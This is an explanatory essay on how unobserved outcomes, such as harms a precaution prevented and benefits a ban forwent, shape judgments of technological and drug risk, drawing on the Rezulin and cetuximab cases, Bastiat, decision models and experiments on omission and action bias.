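# Prevented Harms and Forgone Benefits: How Unseen Outcomes Affect Judgments of Technological Risk

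## The problem of outcomes that nobody observes

Governments can allow, delay, limit or forbid a new technology, and each choice leaves different evidence. If a government allows a dangerous technology, people get hurt, and doctors or investigators can often identify them. If it restrains one, the people this saves never find out, and those who would have benefited usually don't either. Psychologists, economists and risk analysts have asked whether this leads people to undervalue precautions that worked, trust precautions that did nothing, or overlook the benefits a precaution prevented. The problem arises in drug regulation, disaster planning, nuclear power and, more recently, arguments about how fast to develop artificial intelligence. In every case, nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different decision.

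### Two deaths

Audrey LaRue Jones, a 55-year-old high school teacher in St. Louis, did not have diabetes. She volunteered for a federal trial of ways to prevent it in people at high risk. In the trial she took troglitazone, a diabetes pill that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved and that had been sold in the United States as Rezulin since March 1997. She died on May 17, 1998, after liver failure and a transplant. NIDDK (1998), the government institute behind the trial, reported that a panel of three experts thought damage from the drug was "probably" the cause. By the time Rezulin left the market in March 2000, there were 63 confirmed deaths from liver failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Rise and Fall of the Killer Drug Rezulin* (2000). Experts put the real toll at perhaps ten times that, because doctors and hospitals report such cases voluntarily.

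Abigail Burroughs was a student at the University of Virginia with cancer of the head and neck. *High Stakes* (2001), an account in the university's student newspaper, The Cavalier Daily, describes months of petitions to AstraZeneca and ImClone for drugs still in testing. Her cancer did not meet the entry criteria for their trials, and neither company would supply its drug outside a trial. At the end of May 2001 a trial in San Antonio accepted her, but she was too weak to travel, and she died on June 9. The FDA approved ImClone's drug, now called cetuximab, for her type of cancer on March 1, 2006.

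Her case is harder to interpret than Jones's. *FDA Approval for Cetuximab*, a summary by the agency's cancer-drug officials, reports that 12.6% of 103 patients with recurrent or metastatic disease responded to the drug alone after chemotherapy had failed, and half of those responses lasted less than six months. Previously untreated patients at an earlier stage did much better. Their median survival was 49 months with cetuximab and radiation, compared with 29.3 months with radiation alone. Nobody can say where in that range Burroughs would have fallen, or whether the drug would have helped her at all. It is also unclear who was responsible. Her father's organization later brought a lawsuit that blamed federal regulations, according to Scientific American's *Experimental Drugs on Trial*, but the student newspaper reported that the companies turned her down.

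### Four outcomes

Suppose a government must allow or restrict a technology without knowing whether it does more harm than good or more good than harm. Four results are possible.

| | The government allows it | The government restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| **In truth harmful** | *Wrong approval.* Observers see injured people, whom they can name and count. | *Right refusal.* A prevented harm. Observers see nothing happen. |
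| **In truth safe and useful** | *Right approval.* Observers see users and sales, and some of the benefits. | *Wrong refusal.* A forgone benefit. Observers see nothing happen, and existing losses continue as before. |

A prevented harm is damage that a precaution stopped from happening. A forgone benefit is a gain that people would have had if the government had allowed a technology, or allowed it sooner. In drug regulation, a wrong approval is close to a Type I error, concluding that a drug works when it does not. A wrong refusal is close to a Type II error, failing to detect a real effect.

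An observer cannot distinguish a ban that averted a catastrophe from one that averted nothing, because no catastrophe follows either. Permitting a technology does produce evidence of its harms, but people are hurt in the process. The FDA knew of four deaths from Rezulin in early November 1997 and 21 by the following July, and the argument over the drug eventually ended as deaths accumulated. If the agency had listened to John Gueriguian, the medical officer who first reviewed the drug and concluded in 1996 that it was unfit for approval, Jones and the others would not have died of it. But Gueriguian would have had no way to show that he was right, and the manufacturer could have kept complaining, with some plausibility, that one cautious official had kept a new treatment from millions of diabetics.

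Even when a victim is visible, the cause may not be. A jury awarded $253 million to the widow of Robert Ernst, who had been taking the painkiller Vioxx when he died. State law cut the award to about $26 million, and in 2008 a Texas appeals court threw it out because it found no evidence that a clot triggered by the drug had killed him (Associated Press, *Awards in Vioxx cases are scrapped in Texas, N.J*, 2008). Yet the manufacturer's own study had shown that Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. The drug very probably had victims, but it is hard to prove who they were because heart attacks are common anyway. Rezulin's harm was easier to notice because sudden liver failure is rare. When a technology slightly raises the rate of a common disease, the damage can be almost as hard to see as the benefits lost through a ban.

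The benefits of an allowed technology can go unobserved in the same way. Rezulin (troglitazone) did some good. *Effect of Sitagliptin and Metformin on Prediabetes Progression to Type 2 Diabetes* describes a randomized trial in which 133 women who had had diabetes in pregnancy took the drug and another 133 took a placebo. About 12.1% of the placebo group developed diabetes each year, against 5.5% of those on the drug. The women it protected could not have known who they were, and the benefit could be seen only by comparing the two groups.

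### Bastiat's shoemaker

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the best-known statement of the general problem in his pamphlet *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, published in July 1850. A householder's son breaks a window, and onlookers console the father by saying that such accidents keep glaziers in work. The glazier does earn six francs, and everyone can see it. But if the window had survived, the father might have spent the six francs on shoes, and he would have had both the shoes and the window. The shoemaker has lost a sale without knowing it, and nobody speaks up for him. Bastiat observes that this third character always stays in the background, and that a good economist, unlike a bad one, counts him.

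Overlooking the shoemaker in Bastiat's parable of the broken window is an example of what psychologists now call opportunity cost neglect. This means failing to consider other uses of the same money or time unless reminded.

People often cite Bastiat against regulation, since the forgone benefits of a ban resemble the shoemaker's lost sale. But nearly all the unseen effects he discusses are forgone benefits. In the next chapter of the pamphlet, a deputy proposes to discharge 100,000 soldiers and save taxpayers 100 million francs. If opponents answer that France needs the men to keep out invaders, Bastiat says he has no rebuttal, and that the claim may be true or false. He attacks only the idea that an army is worth having because it gives its suppliers business. He sets aside the invasion that the army may be preventing, though it is just as invisible as the unsold shoes. Anyone who applies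 his argument to dangerous technologies has to count such prevented harms too.

### The preparedness paradox and its neighbours

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to conclude from the success of a precaution that the danger was never serious. Levees, a standard example, keep a plain dry for so long that people come to think it does not flood, and they build on it.

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. In July 1949 General Omar Bradley told a congressional subcommittee that military planners faced a preparedness paradox, because enough readiness might bankrupt the country but the army could not do its job without it. He was describing a budget dilemma, which does not involve misreading a success. Writers on terrorism used the phrase in 2014 for the awkwardness of preparing a public whose abilities officials do not trust. In 2017 the consultancy Roland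 Berger applied it to aerospace and defence executives who felt well prepared for political upheavals they could not influence but less prepared for technical changes they could influence. The present meaning took hold with COVID-19. In the spring of 2020 commentators pointed out that the better a country contained the epidemic, the less evidence its citizens would see that containment had been necessary. Writers have since applied the phrase to the Year 2000 computer problem and the ozone layer.

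Calling an uneventful outcome an example of the preparedness paradox assumes that the danger was real, which is usually the point in dispute. Defenders of a useless precaution can invoke the paradox as easily as defenders of a good one, so it takes outside evidence to tell which precautions worked.

People often confuse the paradox with the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that sets off the behaviour that falsifies it. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. Econlib, an economics reference site, links Bastiat's unseen effects to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 article on unanticipated consequences, and *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists public predictions among the sources of surprise that Merton identified. The prophecy concerns how a disaster was avoided, while the paradox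 concerns what people believe afterwards. Either can occur without the other, since a prophecy can defeat itself even if nobody misjudges why the disaster didn't happen, and a levee can make nearby residents complacent even if nobody predicted a flood.

The prevention paradox, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981, is that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Rose gave the example of Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each run a minimal risk, but there are so many of them that they have half of the affected babies, while mothers of 40 and over have only 13%. Doctors express the same idea as the number needed to treat, which *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* connects with Rose's paradox. At the rates in the troglitazone trial, about fifteen women had to take the drug for a year to prevent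 one case of diabetes. Because each person gains so little, public support for such measures may be weak, according to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*. During the pandemic, some people used Rose's term for the complaint that lockdowns must have been pointless because the predicted wave never came. That complaint is an example of the preparedness paradox, whereas Rose's paradox holds even when everyone knows exactly how many cases a measure prevented.

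### Acts, omissions and defaults

Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. A regulator shows it by treating a death caused by an approved drug as worse than a death caused by the lack of one, only because approving a drug is an action. Action bias, by contrast, is a preference for doing something when doing nothing would work at least as well. An example is responding to a frightening accident with a new rule that would not have prevented it.

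Whether a decision counts as an act or an omission depends on the default, the course of events people treat as normal when they measure costs and harms. Before approval, the default is a world without the drug, so approving it is the act. Once the drug is on sale, withdrawing it is the act. Omission bias should therefore make regulators reluctant both to approve new drugs and to withdraw existing ones. The FDA's handling of Rezulin is consistent with reluctance to withdraw, though there are other possible explanations. Britain announced the drug's withdrawal on December 1, 1997, after reports of six deaths. The FDA changed the label four times between late 1997 and June 1999 but left the drug on sale.

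Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. It most affects those who allow something rather than block it, because the results of their decisions are the ones people see. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late correction. Near misses are among the few direct signs that a danger was real when no disaster followed.

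### Two wrong decisions, and who gets blamed

The Abigail Alliance, which Burroughs's father founded, asked the FDA to let companies sell some experimental drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I, the first stage of human testing, which usually involves 20 to 80 people. It argued that the later stages could mean a delay "that is fatal" for such patients. In its 2003 reply, the FDA wrote of an "inevitable tension" between early availability and sufficient data, and said that it needed enough experience with a drug to detect serious side effects. The D.C. Circuit quoted this reply in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), when it ruled that patients have no constitutional right to these drugs.

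David Graham, the FDA specialist who studied Rezulin's toll, estimated that one patient in 1,800 would suffer liver failure. At that rate, a study of 80 people has about a 4% chance of including at least one case, and a study of 3,000 has about an 81% chance. Waiting for the larger study protects people like Jones, but when a drug is good, it also keeps the drug from people who may die before the results come in.

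Drug lag is the delay between a medicine's availability in one country and its availability in another, or between when a regulator could have approved it and when it did. The Alliance's campaigners gave an example in The Wall Street Journal (2007). Eloxatin, for advanced colorectal cancer, had approval in at least 29 other countries when the FDA turned it down in March 2000. The campaigners wrote that about 40,000 Americans died without getting it between January 2002, when they began asking for access, and its approval that August. That figure counts everyone who died without the drug, far more people than it would have kept alive. Counting this way for drugs still in testing would overstate the benefit further, since four out of five fail along the way, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) noted. Still, a forgone benefit can be real even when the estimate of it is inflated. One way to handle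 both errors together is Bayesian decision analysis, which chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss, given stated probabilities and losses for each kind of error.

Rezulin is a good reason to doubt that officials will always lean towards refusal, even though wrong approvals produce identifiable victims. Drug companies had criticized the FDA for being slower than European regulators, and lawmakers of both parties were pushing it to speed up. The agency gave Rezulin a six-month review, its first fast-track review of a diabetes pill. It took Gueriguian off the case after the manufacturer complained about his language. Murray Lumpkin, who managed the agency's response to unexpected deaths, was also directly responsible for getting new drugs approved faster. In March 1999, an advisory committee that had Graham's estimate of at least 430 liver failures voted 11 to 1 to keep the drug on the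 market.

How visible these outcomes are depends largely on the observer. A manufacturer sees a refusal as lost sales, and sales of Rezulin came to $2.1 billion before it was withdrawn. Organized patients also see the harm of a refusal, which the Alliance linked to a particular person, but the general public mostly does not. Officials have reason to fear wrongly refusing a drug if Congress blames them for delay, and wrongly approving one if reporters blame them for deaths. The same problem has recently arisen in AI policy with pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Companies that slow down can estimate the revenue they lose, but no one will be able to identify the accident that the slower pace averted or the patient whom a faster one would have cured.

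## Why the two kinds of error leave different traces: the theory

Prevented harms and forgone benefits both go unseen, so invisibility alone cannot explain why people would treat them differently. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms. Only one, in which people misread an uneventful outcome, depends on bad reasoning. The others would operate even if officials, companies and voters handled their evidence perfectly, so teaching people to think more clearly would not remove them.

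### What a quiet outcome shows

Suppose people think there is an even chance that a threat is real. The government prepares, its preparation averts 90% of real threats, and nothing happens. How likely is it now that the threat was real? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how often a real threat and a false alarm would each have ended this way. A real one would have ended quietly nine times in ten, and a false alarm always would. The revised probability is

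ta / (ta + 1 − t)

where t is the initial probability that the threat is real and a is the chance that a real threat ends quietly. With t at 0.5 and a at 0.9, this comes to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. The quiet has barely moved the estimate.

An observer who ignores the preparation, and thinks a threat no one prepared for would pass quietly only one time in ten, uses 0.1 instead of 0.9. The same formula then gives a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, that the threat was real, so the observer concludes that it was almost certainly a false alarm. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which the observer does the arithmetic correctly but leaves out the effect of the precaution.

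If a threat returns every year, as a flood might, even a careful observer should grow less worried as quiet years pass, because a precaution that works 90% of the time would occasionally fail if the threat were real. But the careful observer needs about 22 quiet years to reach the 9% estimate that the careless one reached after one.

In practice people are also unsure whether the precaution works. Suppose it is equally likely to avert 90% of real threats or to be useless, and that when it is useless a real threat still causes no harm one time in ten. If no harm occurs, the probability that the threat was real should fall from 50% to 33%, and the probability that the precaution works should rise from 50% to 63%. This gives both critics and defenders of the precaution some support, but not enough to settle the argument.

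A precaution that partly fails can be more informative than one that fully works. In *To Act or not to Act?*, the economists Fishman and Klunover (2020) give the example of a floodgate. If it holds back all the water, nobody can tell afterwards whether there would have been a flood. If a harmless amount gets past, everybody can see that the gate was needed. In their model, doing nothing always reveals whether the disaster was coming.

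### Voters who cannot check

Fishman and Klunover use this asymmetry to ask when a politician will act against a threat. A competent politician knows the actual probability of disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average probability. Voters don't know which kind they have. After a precaution, there is a probability y that they never learn whether the threat was real. In one version of the model, voters re-elect a politician whose decision looks right given what they know by election day.

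A politician who does nothing therefore loses office if the disaster strikes, and one who acts loses office if voters learn that the threat was false. The politician acts when the probability of disaster is above (1 − y)/(2 − y). This threshold is 50% if voters always find out the truth and 33% if they find out half the time. If they never find out, it falls to zero and the politician acts against practically any threat.

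This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the preparedness paradox. Invisible success protects the politician here, because nobody can prove that the precaution was a waste. The difference is that these voters remember the precaution and infer that the politician probably had grounds for it. So unobservable outcomes can lead to too much preparation as well as too little. The model can also produce too little preparation. Its voters want action whenever the risk is above average. If the average is 5% and voters always learn the truth, they would want protection against a 20% risk, but the politician would not provide it.

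More sophisticated voters, who also consider what a decision reveals about the politician's competence, do worse than voters who judge only by results. An incompetent politician knows only the average risk and so always makes the same choice. If competent politicians varied their decisions with the risk, that choice would signal incompetence, and every politician would avoid it. Fishman and Klunover show that the only stable outcomes are those in which all politicians always act or none ever do, so the competent ones ignore what they know about the risk.

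Distrust can also keep spending on prevention low. In *Preventing Prevention*, the political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2019) model politicians whose motives voters cannot observe. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters for the public good, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model, shows how this could make sense even if nobody misjudges the danger. Half of all politicians are honest and propose a large prevention budget only when the danger warrants it, three years in ten. The other half profit from the contracts and propose one every year. A voter who cannot judge the danger and sees a large budget should put the chance that its sponsor is honest at 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. A random challenger has a 50% chance of being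 honest, so the voter should prefer the challenger. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs then stop proposing large budgets, which makes the next large budget even more likely to come from someone who profits from it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people think this way. In the economic game of *Who Do You Trust?*, players acting as citizens could pay to prevent a disaster, while leaders knew the true cost and could overstate it. Citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less when leaders stood to gain from the exaggeration, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*. The players understood the incentive, but a game cannot show how much this matters in elections. Voters who punish politicians after a disaster are also not necessarily blaming them for the weather. *Learning About Voter Rationality* (2023) points out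 that a disaster lets voters learn things about an incumbent that a quiet year would not have revealed.

### Where officials and developers set the bar

Now take a single decision about a technology. With probability p it is harmful and allowing it does damage H, and otherwise it is useful and allowing it brings a benefit B. Allowing it gains (1 − p)B on average and costs pH, so approval is right when

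p < B/(B + H).

If the possible benefit and the possible harm are equal, the bar stands at 50%.

Suppose an official counts all the harms but only a fifth of the benefits lost through refusal. Replacing B with 0.2B lowers the bar to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. A developer who counts all the benefits but only a fifth of the harms has a bar of 1/1.2, or about 83%. The two will disagree about every technology whose chance of being harmful falls between 17% and 83%, even if they have read the same studies and believe the same probabilities. Their errors can be equally large. If B and H are both 100 lives, the official loses 40 lives on average by refusing a technology with a 30% chance of being harmful, and the developer loses 40 on average by launching one with a 70% chance.

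Neither the official nor the developer has to be irrational. Officials respond to blame, and the FDA risks more of it for a harmful approval than for a delay, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article. Developers respond to what they may have to pay. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020), a firm decides whether to launch a product knowing that its liability is capped below the damage the product could do and that the regulator can penalize it only if damage occurs. A firm that could cover at most a fifth of the damage would have the 83% bar even if every court did its job.

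But developers rarely collect the whole benefit of a technology either. A developer that captured a fifth of the benefits and paid for a fifth of the harms would be back at 50%. Which way a firm leans depends on which share is smaller.

A distorted bar is also hard to detect from the outside. A 17% bar is right if the harm would be five times the benefit, so a regulator that uses one may be protecting its reputation or may simply believe the harm would be that much larger. Its decisions would be the same either way. Critics of a strict regulator have to show that it has the stakes wrong, which they can't do by pointing to its refusals.

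A statistical convention can also imply a choice of weights. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Aleksey Tetenov's 2012 rule for deciding whether to adopt an innovation from an uncertain estimate. A planner calculates the worst expected loss from adopting something inferior and the worst expected loss from rejecting something superior, multiplies the first by a chosen weight, and sets the threshold for adoption so that the two are equal. A planner who puts more weight on wrong adoption therefore requires stronger evidence. For a normally distributed estimate, the usual one-sided test at the 5% level is the right rule for a planner whose weight is about 102. Wrong adoption may deserve that much extra weight in some fields, but anyone who uses the test to decide approval has in effect accepted that weight, whether or not they would defend it.

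### Learning only from what is allowed

Even an official with the right weights has to learn from experience, and experience corrects wrong approvals much more readily than wrong refusals. Banks have the same problem, since they find out whether a customer repays only if they make the loan.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, so they find out when they have overrated something but may never find out when they have underrated it. This biases them against risky and new options, even if they are not cautious by temperament.

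Avoidance needn't be total. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through a learner who tries something k times, then tries it h more times if the early results averaged above zero and only l more times if they did not. Its true average payoff is zero, and σ is the standard deviation of a single payoff. On average, the learner's final estimate is

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)).

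With two early trials, ten more after a good start and one more after a bad start, the formula gives an average error of −0.14σ, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate that is too low. Ten more trials shrink a starting average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one more trial shrinks a starting average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. If a bad start ends the trials altogether, as a ban would, the average error is −0.24σ, and about 68% of learners finish too low.

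These learners take plain averages and ignore how the sample came about, but Denrell finds that most perfect Bayesian learners also end up with a belief below the average when a good start leads to more trials. A minority who are further above it make up the difference, so the Bayesian learners are right on average. A regulator could therefore reason flawlessly and still be more likely than not to underrate a technology it had stopped studying.

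In the worst case the error is permanent. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) analyses a lender or employer that updates its model after every decision but sees results only for the people it accepts. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to a group that is just worth accepting, and chance makes the first estimate for this group slightly too low. The model rejects all of them and gets no new data about them, so the losses keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants. The paper's remedy is to accept applicants whose prospects look poor but are still very uncertain. An older approach, apple tasting, reverses a few refusals at random.

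Denrell and March found that any remedy that keeps a learner from dropping good options too early also keeps the learner with bad ones longer. When the option is a drug, patients bear that risk, and a small controlled trial limits how many of them do.

A refusal doesn't always cut off the evidence, either, because other countries may allow what one country forbids, as happened with Eloxatin. Evidence can also come with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) separate learning by doing, which comes from wider use, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes. Some side effects show up only after both wide use and enough time. In their model, nobody can scale a technology back once it has spread, and the developer may gain more than society does or suffer less of the harm. The regulator knows no more than the developer about the dangers, and possibly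 less. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how quickly the technology can grow and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Waiting still delays the technology's gains in the model.

That assumption of irreversibility limits how much the one-sided evidence can help. A regulator who notices a wrong refusal can lift the ban, but noticing a wrong approval doesn't help much if nobody can withdraw the technology. Learning from permitted cases corrects wrong approvals only when the first harm is small enough to survive and the decision can still be reversed.

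### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some catastrophes would leave no survivors to learn from them. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short essay, imagines two civilizations threatened by asteroids, one that tracks and deflects them and one that does nothing. The second civilization thinks its policy is working for as long as it survives, and if an asteroid hits, no one is left to change their mind. The essay concludes that people should be very sceptical of neglecting such risks, because neglect looks better than it is to those who practise it.

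*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the related claim that observers will underestimate how often fatal catastrophes happen, because they can exist only in histories without one. In one example, a supervolcano erupts with probability P = 0.5 in each period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q = 0.1. Most histories in which people survive will therefore have few eruptions. On average, survivors will find eruptions in PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 1/11 of past periods, while the true probability is 5.5 times as high.

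The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts the arithmetic but argues that it omits a piece of evidence, the fact that anyone survived. Suppose there was one eruption in 11 periods, which was not fatal, and the true chance of an eruption in each period was either 1/2 or 1/11. Given survival, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2, but survival itself is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, just as one head in 11 coin flips would. Thomas adds that a Martian who studied Earth's history, and who would have existed whatever happened here, should reach the same estimate as the people on Earth.

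Thomas expects resistance to the assumption that people should believe the known chances even when an event affects how many people will ever exist, because some theories of how to reason about one's own existence would adjust those chances. Still, the reply seems right about a civilization estimating its own risk from its own past. The selection problem arises for someone who goes looking for survivors. Thomas compares seeking out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, whose long lives prove nothing about the diet, with choosing people at random when they are young and finding that they all reach 100. An outsider who surveyed only surviving civilizations that had ignored asteroids would be doing the first kind of study.

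Even if Thomas is right, a short record without a catastrophe may be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. The geological record covers billions of years of asteroids and volcanoes, but a new technology has no comparable record.

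## Laboratory experiments on actions, omissions and hidden costs

An official who counts every harm but only a fifth of the lost benefits will block too much, and fear of blame alone can lead an official to count that way. Psychologists have studied whether people make similar judgments when they have no blame to fear. Most of the evidence comes from university students and paid online participants who read short scenarios about vaccines, runaway trains and a tennis match.

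### Flu vaccine and salad dressing

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would remove that danger but would itself kill some children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000, but most people set a much lower limit. The average limit among these people was about 5 in 10,000, according to Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. Someone with a limit of 5 treats a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu.

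The reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when Ritov and Baron told people that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, so much of the objection seems to have been to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. The reluctance grew when they said the deaths would fall within a "risk group", although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who belonged to the group. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 1,800 may raise the same worry if doctors can't tell in advance which patient it will be.

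Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied the question outside medicine. John, a club tennis player, has reached a final against the professional Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it on his own and John says nothing. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

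Each of 57 students rated John's morality in every ending on a scale from 0 to −100 and explained their ratings. Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and one did the opposite. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police to protect a fellow resident or tells them nothing, and 68% rated saying nothing as less bad. Among students who drew the distinction, the ratings differed by about 28 points on average.

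Most of the students who judged the silence more leniently explained that John had played a smaller part in causing the stomach ache. Spranca and his co-authors call this a bias because John wants the same result and knows the same facts in both endings, and could prevent the harm by speaking. Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm, think that doing harm can be worse than allowing it when everything else is equal. If they are right, the students may not have been wrong. The distinction is less persuasive for a public official, who is responsible for both the people a decision would hurt and the people it would save.

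The effect was smaller in a version where John was just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it. Of 36 students, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not, and only 10 of those 33 still thought speaking was worse. But the researchers had also stopped telling students how the match turned out and changed how they asked for the ratings, and either change may have contributed to the drop.

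In the experiment closest to regulation, 48 students considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In half the cases, Spranca and colleagues swapped the two percentages. The students rated treating and not treating from −100 to 100, imagining themselves as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official deciding for many patients. These are their average ratings as the official.

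| | Option with the 15% risk | Option with the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 62 | −38 |
| Treat | 46 | −68 |

The students rated doing nothing better than treatment at both levels of risk, condemning a harmful treatment much more than a harmful failure to treat. The average gap was 23 points for the official, 14 for the patient and 11 for the physician, though the differences between the roles could easily be due to chance. But this rarely led the students to prefer the riskier option. They preferred doing nothing in only 19 of 144 comparisons when treatment was safer, and treatment in 3 of 144 when doing nothing was safer.

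### Blaming others and choosing for oneself

The early experiments showed each student all the endings side by side, which might have prompted them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, registered their plan in advance and gave each of 313 American online participants only one ending per story. Those who read about the harmful act still rated it more immoral than others rated the harmful silence, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the act would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the silence about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

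Each participant in this replication saw only one ending, so participants could assume that someone who acts means more harm than someone who stays silent. To some extent they did, since they rated the acts as more intentional. The original experiments were designed to rule out this assumption. The replication therefore measures omission bias mixed with a fairly reasonable guess about motives.

In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and again found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 (negligible) to 0.77 (large). Some of their tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish positive results than null ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, as one might have expected from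 the brain-damage experiment.

People also punish acts more than omissions when punishing costs them money. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had 580 people across their experiments play a repeated game in groups of five. In each round, one player could press a button to gain 40 units, which cost a second player 120. Two others could repair the damage at a cost of 40. If neither did, the fifth player could propose fines for the player who had pressed the button and the two who had not repaired the damage. If the victim accepted the proposal, the victim and the fifth player paid one unit for every three they took away. Players fined the act more heavily than the omissions, although they fined the omissions a good deal too.

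The researchers suspected that players might have a practical reason for fining acts rather than omissions. When one person drops litter on a beach, everybody there fails to pick it up, so it is easier to punish only the litterer. They tested this with a second version of the game in which the harm took two acts and only one omission, which made the omitter cheaper to fine. Players shifted a little towards fining the omitter, but on the whole they still preferred to fine those who had acted.

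The litter example fits drug regulation fairly well. When an approved drug causes harm, people can identify the agency that approved it, whereas those who wanted to blame someone for Abigail Burroughs's death could choose among several parties.

The evidence that people avoid acting when making their own choices is weaker. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) gave 103 students and 192 other adults a vaccination decision in which the risks of the disease and the vaccine balanced. Someone with omission bias should refuse, but a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb argue that the measures in earlier studies had misleadingly made people look reluctant. This could happen with a question about the highest tolerable risk, because only an answer of 9 or so shows no bias, so most careless or confused answers will look like reluctance.

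Participants' intentions to vaccinate also depended on how much regret they expected to feel if things went badly. This expected regret gave some a reason to vaccinate and others a reason not to. Few mentioned action or inaction as such when they explained their choices.

In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new data that still showed the bias under methods they considered appropriate. But they conceded that people object mainly to causing harm directly, more than to acting as such, and that some of their subjects had the opposite bias and preferred to act. They argued that the bias would still be worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority had it.

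The effect of a biased minority depends on how a society makes the decision. Suppose a third of people have the bias. If parents decide separately, up to a third of children could go unvaccinated. If a committee of 11 randomly chosen people decides by majority vote, biased members would outnumber the others only about 12% of the time. If any single member could block approval, 99% of such committees would include someone inclined to block it because of the bias.

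Studies of real parents have not settled whether omission bias leads people to resist vaccines. In a 1994 mail survey, 103 readers of a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine answered questions about their own children. Those with a stronger omission bias were more resistant to the vaccine. But parents who refused it were also more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which could explain their refusal without omission bias. Sherman and colleagues (2021), in *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, found that parents with a stronger omission bias trusted medical providers less, gave vaccination a lower priority, and expected to feel more culpable if the vaccine did harm. These are correlations, and distrust of doctors may have led to the omission bias.

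### When people would rather act

People sometimes prefer to act even when leaving things alone would be as good or better. Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, surveyed people about hypothetical environmental choices. When people could help only one of two sites, they chose to improve one rather than keep the other from getting worse, although the framing made this distinction arbitrary. Some also chose gains that required them to impose losses. If the preference for improvement holds when real money is at stake, it would put prevention at a disadvantage, because prevention produces no visible improvement.

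The best-known example of action bias comes from football. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) studied 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers have to commit before they can clearly see where the ball is going. According to the Guardian's *Goalkeeper v shooter* (2023), shooters sent 39.2% of kicks to the left, 32.2% to the right and 28.7% down the middle, while keepers stayed in the middle only 6.3% of the time. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The art of the save for goalie and investor* reports that keepers who stayed saved 33.3% of kicks, compared with 14.2% for those who jumped left and 12.6% for those who jumped right.

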